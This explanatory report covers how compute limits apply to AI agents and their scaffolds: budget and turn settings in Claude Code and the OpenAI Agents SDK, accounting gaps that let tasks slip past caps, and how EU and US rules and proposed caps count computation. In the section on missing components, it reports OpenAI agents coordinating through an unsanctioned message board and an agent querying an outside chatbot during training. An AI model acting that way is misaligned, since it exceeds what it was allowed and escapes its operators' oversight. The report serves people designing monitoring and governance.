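Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists the limits an operator can set when running Claude Code unattended. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the same limits for a software kit used to build Claude Code into other programs. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the equivalent settings in OpenAI's kit, the Agents SDK.

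| Setting | What it counts | What happens at the limit | When the count restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude API, maximum tokens | Output tokens | The reply is cut off | Every request |
| Claude API, task budget | New text the model reads or writes | Nothing certain, since the budget is advisory | Every user message that contains no tool results |
| Claude Code, maximum turns | Rounds of tool use | The run ends with an error | Every run, and for messages still waiting when a turn hits the limit |
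| Claude Code, maximum budget | Estimated dollars spent on models, including sub-agents | New sub-agents fail and background ones stop | Every resumed run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, maximum turns | Passes through the agent's loop | An error, or a reply the developer has prepared | Every run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, tool timeout | Running time of one tool call | An error, if the developer chooses that option | Every tool call |

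None of the six settings counts FLOP, but the dollar budget in Claude Code comes closest to limiting a whole task because it includes spending by sub-agents. The budget relies on an estimate that can differ from the bill, and spending can pass the cap, so Anthropic advises operators to leave some room. It also covers only spending on models, so the computation used by a long-running program doesn't count towards it.

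Claude Code doesn't limit turns or spending unless the operator sets those limits. Ye and Tan cite a four-agent system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days. The company had set no budget and discovered the problem when it received a $47,000 bill.

A limit on turns is a poor substitute for a limit on spending, because one turn can cost far more than another. When Khan ran the same faulty task in several frameworks with a spending target of about half a cent, runs with turn limits overshot the target by up to 1,395%. Tools that tracked dollars did better, but they checked only after each call, so they let through one call too many.

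### Common accounting errors

Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 open-source projects, along with 47 related requests and known gaps. The problems recur in software by different developers, but Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the collection can't show how common the problems are. Five errors matter particularly for a compute limit, and each leaves signs in the system's records.

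A compute cap can restart partway through a piece of work. In Anthropic's API, a user who types "Continue." after the model has stopped starts a new task budget, although earlier text still counts while it remains in the context window. The work then appears in the records as several tasks, each ending near its cap and starting from the previous one's notes. The operator can add up the real total by giving the work one identifier that stays the same across restarts.

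Counting tokens misses the time that tools spend running. The example model needs 100 seconds to write 10,000 tokens. If the log contains 10,000 tokens and the task took three hours, the model spent only a small part of that time writing. The rest may only have been spent waiting for a person, so the operator needs the operating system's record of processor time to check whether programs were running. The operator can also use that record to detect programs that ran in the background while the model was writing, which leave no gap in the log.

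A task that opens files it didn't create, or starts with a conversation already in its history, may be continuing earlier work. Some products are designed to carry work over in this way. OpenAI offers a service that saves an agent's session between tasks, and sessions in its Agents SDK load the earlier conversation before each run. The operator can compare what is in storage at the start and end of every task, then either clear it or count the earlier computation toward the new task's limit.

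When a system can read answers computed earlier, a task that takes a lot of computation can appear to take almost none. In the records, the system reads an old file and then answers correctly with far fewer calls than its method should need. Casper and colleagues describe the same problem in model development. The widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it.

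One proposal would count all the computation a developer uses to produce the final system, but exempt free, openly available resources. To stop developers from releasing their own components just to exempt them, regulators could still count anything the developer released in, for example, the previous six months. By analogy, the count for a single task would exclude the computation behind a public library of search algorithms but include the computation the operator used last week to build a table of answers.

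Some of the system's computation may be billed to someone other than the operator. A search service may use its own language model to summarize results, or a user may connect the system to a personal account with another AI company. The network log then shows requests with no matching charge on the operator's bill. The operator can estimate the missing computation from market prices. If a request would normally cost 10 cents and similar models cost $1 per million tokens, the request used about 100,000 tokens, which is 2×10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for a model the size of the example model.

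Even a complete set of bills depends on accurate reports from the providers. Khan points out that every count the customer keeps relies on the provider's usage figures, which may be missing when someone cancels a reply halfway through.

### Components missing from the list

A tally covers only the components the operator knows about, so one drawn up beforehand would have missed two channels that OpenAI's agents used in 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned shared message board. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had queried an outside chatbot. The message board was shared memory, and the chatbot query was a sub-call.

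A cloud company's records can reveal some of the computation missing from an operator's tallies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies estimate how much computation each customer uses, and notes that a customer's total is an upper bound on any single job. If the cloud company measures 5×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and the operator's tallies add up to 2×10<sup>19</sup>, the other 3×10<sup>19</sup> went to work the operator hasn't listed, or to errors in the estimates. The bound holds only for work on that company's machines, so it would not cover a chatbot running elsewhere.

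To catch such a sub-call, the operator has to control the system's connections to the outside. Zhu and Wang assume that every outside action has to pass through a gateway, which refuses any action without a reserved budget. Their guarantees don't cover actions that bypass the gateway, so the budget's reliability depends on how well the system's security prevents them.

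## Compare how laws and proposed caps count computation

None of the main AI laws requires an operator to count the computation used by every component of a task. Compute rules in Europe and the United States count the computation used to train a model, and almost none of what the model and its scaffold use afterwards. These rules set thresholds rather than caps, so a developer may train a model above the threshold but then takes on extra duties, such as safety testing.

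### What the EU AI Act counts

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. *Recital 111*, an explanatory note to the Act, extends this total to everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model).

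A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, and that developers use about 20 tokens per parameter. Training the example model would have taken about 1.2×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on these assumptions, or about an eighth of the threshold.

Because the count stops at deployment, whether a computation counts can depend on its use. In the earlier example, a loop with three levels of sub-calls used about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a developer used the loop to generate training data for a new model, all of that computation would count and would be enough to put the model over the threshold, but none would count if the loop answered a customer's question.

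The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 4×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so a company can give the model a memory, a code interpreter and a thousand sub-calls without getting any closer to that threshold.

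The guidelines are stricter about shrinking a model. A developer can distil a large model (train a smaller one to imitate it) or quantize it (store its weights less precisely). According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the smaller version's total must include the computation used to train the original.

### Models, systems and tools

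The Act treats a model as one component of an AI system. The European Commission explains in an FAQ that a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. An AI agent will typically be a system with a general-purpose model inside it, so the rules for both models and systems apply.

The Act's rules for systems depend mainly on what a system does, not on how much it computes. The Act bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as law enforcement, although those requirements do not apply yet. Two systems that do the same job fall under the same rules, even if one makes a thousand sub-calls and the other makes none.

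One part of the rules for models does take tools into account. The European Commission can use criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Recital 111 lists some of them, including the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The Commission adds that tool use can be decisive.

This is the closest the Act comes to counting a scaffold. But the Commission has to designate each model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so someone first has to notice what the model can do with tools. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer, who may not know which tools customers have connected.

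### Thresholds in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates, have further duties.

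New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also started from 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered some models distilled from larger ones as well. Neither state's threshold includes the computation a finished model uses to answer customers.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to mentioning scaffolds. Its definition of a derivative, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". However, the model itself had to be over the threshold, so the bill would not have covered a powerful scaffold around a smaller model.

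### Computation at the time of use

The main objection to training thresholds is that a developer can train a smaller model and make up the difference when people use it, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for this exchange, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training = pre-training + 0.7 × computation per use.

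If a developer trains a model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a customer then uses 10,000 times the usual computation on each question, the effective total rises by 2.8 orders of magnitude to about 6×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This is above both the European and the Californian thresholds, although the training run was far below either.

Pistillo and Villalobos use two exchange rates, depending on the task.

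| Estimate | Increase in computation per use | Equivalent increase in training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ord's rule | 10,000 times | About 600 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

These estimates aren't independent, because they all draw on a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson. Pistillo and Villalobos also caution that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure this trade-off.

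Ord points out that this exchange has limits, because many methods reach a plateau after which more computation brings no improvement. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. But Ord notes that developers were quickly finding ways past these plateaus. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as the smaller o1-mini. AISI more recently found that a larger token budget helps newer models more than older ones, which also suggests that developers are getting past the plateaus.

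*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that computation at the time of use also has diminishing returns. If doubling one kind of computation makes up for halving the other, a developer who gains little from more training will soon gain little from longer reasoning too. That limits how capable a small model can become, but a training threshold still fails once one kind of computation can replace the other over a factor of about ten.

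Pistillo and Villalobos propose to count the excess. They start from the computation that a model of a given size would normally need per use, convert anything above that into training compute, and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP normally uses about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. If a developer uses 10<sup>15</sup> instead, they treat the model as if its training had taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. (They call this an excess of three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

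The proposal's units are a bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos say they mean computation per request, but 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP is roughly what a model of that size uses for a single token. The example model uses 2×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to write a 10,000-token reply, so the rule, applied literally, would put the model over the European threshold the first time it wrote a long answer. A regulator could instead define a normal request, but would then have to decide how long a normal answer is and revise that figure as models change.

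Ord raises the more general difficulty that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that includes use would regulate dangerous uses of an object. A developer can finish a model that is safely under the limit, and a customer can put it over the limit a month later by making 10,000 attempts at one problem. As a compromise, Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for most models but lowering it to perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this is more complicated and leaves fewer clear lines.

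Even a perfect count of FLOP during use would miss part of what a scaffold adds, because tools such as Toolformer's calculator can help a great deal with hardly any extra computation. In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argued more broadly that compute thresholds don't account for the many techniques that "dramatically improve performance" without adding to training FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos list scaffolding among the techniques that still need study.

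### Thresholds as a first screen

Supporters of training thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to pick out models for closer examination, not measure their danger exactly. The European threshold largely works this way. According to the European Commission, a developer whose model reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer who thinks the model is less capable than its training compute suggests can argue for an exemption.

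This is a good reply for a model above the threshold, because its developer has to test it anyway and can test it with tools and memory. But the results may go out of date when someone builds a better scaffold. For example, a developer who had tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with only the weaker harness would have badly underestimated it.

The screen triggers no test for a model below the threshold. Whether that matters depends on what regulators are looking for. In Pati and colleagues' experiment, Google's cheap Flash-Lite model with tools beat the Pro model without them, but Pro led again when both had tools. If regulators want to find the most capable systems at any given time, training compute is still a reasonable guide, since the best models can use scaffolds too. The Act defines high-impact capabilities in this relative way, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most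 advanced models.

A training-compute threshold is a much weaker screen if the aim is to find every system that can do a particular dangerous task. A model trained with little compute but given a good scaffold may be able to do the task a year or two after the leading models can, and no rule based on training compute would require anyone to check.

The European threshold is also likely to cover too many models. About 20 models were above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's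 priorities for the year, but the text as amended to July still contains the old figure. Raising it would save regulators from examining unremarkable models, but it would also leave more models that anyone can build a scaffold around without triggering a test.

### Measures that apply while a model is running

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines how governments could regulate the running system instead of the training run. It counts tools and scaffolding as part of the deployed system, along with the model, and argues that an agent's capability lies as much in the scaffolding as in the model. It sorts 20 possible measures into three groups: monitoring records what a system does, verification checks that the records are true, and enforcement restricts the system.

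Ansari calls a measure deployable if at least one major provider already sells the technology it needs. Fifteen of the 20 measures meet this test, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud services.

| Category | Deployable | Not yet deployable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Token counts, counts of hidden reasoning and cached text, records of the region that served a request, customer identity | Logs of which parts of the model were active, energy use per request |
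| Verification | Signed tool calls, reports of capability tests, records of sources, visible reasoning | Secure hardware that attests which model ran, cryptographic proofs of the computation, a certificate for each output |
| Enforcement | Access licences, output filters, regional restrictions, rate limits, permissions for actions, isolated environments for tools, off-switches | None |

A measure counts as "deployable" if a product exists, whether or not a regulator could rely on it. Ansari therefore also rates each measure against four kinds of adversary (a developer, the company that runs the model, a user, and someone who fine-tunes the model), each with low, medium or high resources. Of the 20 measures, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines, and 17 are inadequate, mostly because they depend on the platform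 operator's cooperation.

These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the measures, agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two.

Few of the measures limit the amount of computation. Permissions can stop an agent from sending an email, and an isolated environment can stop the agent's programs from damaging files outside it, but neither necessarily stops a program from running for a week. Token counts leave out computation done by a customer's own interpreter or by another company's model.

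Rate limits are the most useful of the 20 for this purpose, because they apply to all the requests from an account, however its scaffold organizes them. According to Ansari, Anthropic allows customers in its first tier 30,000 input tokens a minute, and some in its fourth tier up to 10 million. The system in the example with 1,000 sub-calls reads 90 million tokens, which would take at least nine minutes in the fourth tier and at least 50 hours in the first.

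### Caps on running computation

A more direct approach is to limit how fast any AI may compute. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping a model's training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and an AI system's running speed at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. The speed cap is 1,000 times the ceiling that Trazzi and Yampolskiy used in 2018, which was an estimate of the human brain's speed.

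At 100 tokens a second, one copy of the example model uses 2×10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, so five million copies could run at once under Aguirre's cap. Whether the cap restricts a scaffold depends on which copies count as one system. Suppose 1,000 copies are working together on a task.

| What counts as one system | How the 1,000 copies count | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each copy of the model | 1,000 systems, each at a five-millionth of the cap | No amount of cooperation can exceed the cap |
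| All copies working on one task | One system, at a five-thousandth of the cap | One task can continue another's work |
| All copies with the same weights | One system, together with every other customer's copies | A popular model exceeds the cap because it has many users |
| Everything that exchanges data | One system, including its programs and any outside models | The boundary could extend across much of the internet |

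Counting by task seems the most sensible of these, since it includes sub-calls to other models and doesn't penalize a company for having many customers. But someone still has to identify tasks correctly. For example, the OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board would have counted as separate systems until someone discovered the board.

The cap would therefore restrict small systems working together only if the definition included their connections and there were millions of them. A lower cap would restrict smaller groups, but to allow no more than ten copies of the example model per task, it would have to be 2×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, which is less than a single modern data-centre chip can do.

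A cap on speed also doesn't limit total computation. A system running at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for a year would perform about 3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, three times what Aguirre would allow for training. The loop with three levels of sub-calls, which uses 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would finish in a little over two days at that speed.

Any fixed figure will also permit more capable systems as algorithms improve. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three per year. If the computation needed to run a model fell at the same rate, then after five years a system at the cap could do what would have needed about 240 times the cap at the start.

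### Caps on hardware

A cap on the chips themselves avoids having to define a system, because a scaffold's models have to run on some machine. A limit on that machine covers sub-calls, repeated attempts and long reasoning, even if the rule doesn't list them. Ansari similarly argues that a developer can't escape a control on hardware by moving computation from training to use, because both have to run on hardware. Ansari's companion paper on hardware lists measures such as tracking where chips are and slowing them down or disabling them remotely.

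Such a cap would have to cover chips in different places, because a scaffold needs very little communication between them. In the example with 1,000 sub-calls, the prompts and replies come to 100 million tokens, or about 400 megabytes. An ordinary 100-megabit-a-second office connection could transfer that in about half a minute, while the computation takes 2×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Training usually needs much faster links between chips, so regulators could slow it by restricting those links, but this would barely affect a scaffold. Ord also notes that governments can't find this kind of computation just by watching the largest data centres.

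A hardware cap tight enough to affect a scaffold would also restrict many other chip users. Twenty chips at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each could in theory run all 1,000 copies of the example model. A cap low enough to prevent that would affect thousands of ordinary businesses and laboratories, many of which use the same chips for work such as medical imaging. A cap at Aguirre's figure would affect only operators with around 100,000 such chips, but it would not restrict the 1,000 copies.

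A cap on AI chips would also miss the code interpreter, which runs on an ordinary processor. It would miss models that people run on home computers or split across volunteers' machines, unless it covered consumer hardware too.

### Caps on whole organizations

A regulator could instead limit the total computation that one organization uses, including what it runs on its own machines and what it buys from cloud companies and model providers. Like a hardware cap, this limit would cover scaffolds without having to mention them. It would also cover a task that runs for several days, restarts its budget or calls models from different companies, as long as the same organization pays for all of it.

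Providers already apply limits of this kind to their own customers, but an organization can open accounts with several providers. A legal cap would need cloud companies and model providers to identify their customers and report each customer's total to the same authority. It would also have to count affiliated companies together, as SB 53 does for revenue, or a company could split the work among subsidiaries.

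Computing totals reveal less about people than records of individual requests. Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. An organization's total could come from its bills, without anyone reading its prompts.

The disadvantage is that a total doesn't distinguish one enormous task from many small ones. If a company's 10,000 employees each use a million tokens a day, together they use 10<sup>10</sup> tokens, or 2×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP with the example model. A cap that allows this would also let one employee run the 1,000-sub-call task 100 times in a day, or make 200 attempts at a 14-hour cybersecurity task, using AISI's estimate of 50 million tokens per attempt. A cap low enough to prevent that would stop most of the company's staff from using the model at all.

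An organization's total also excludes computation by free services, a contractor's computer or a model running on an employee's laptop. Several organizations could split a task so that each stays within its own cap.
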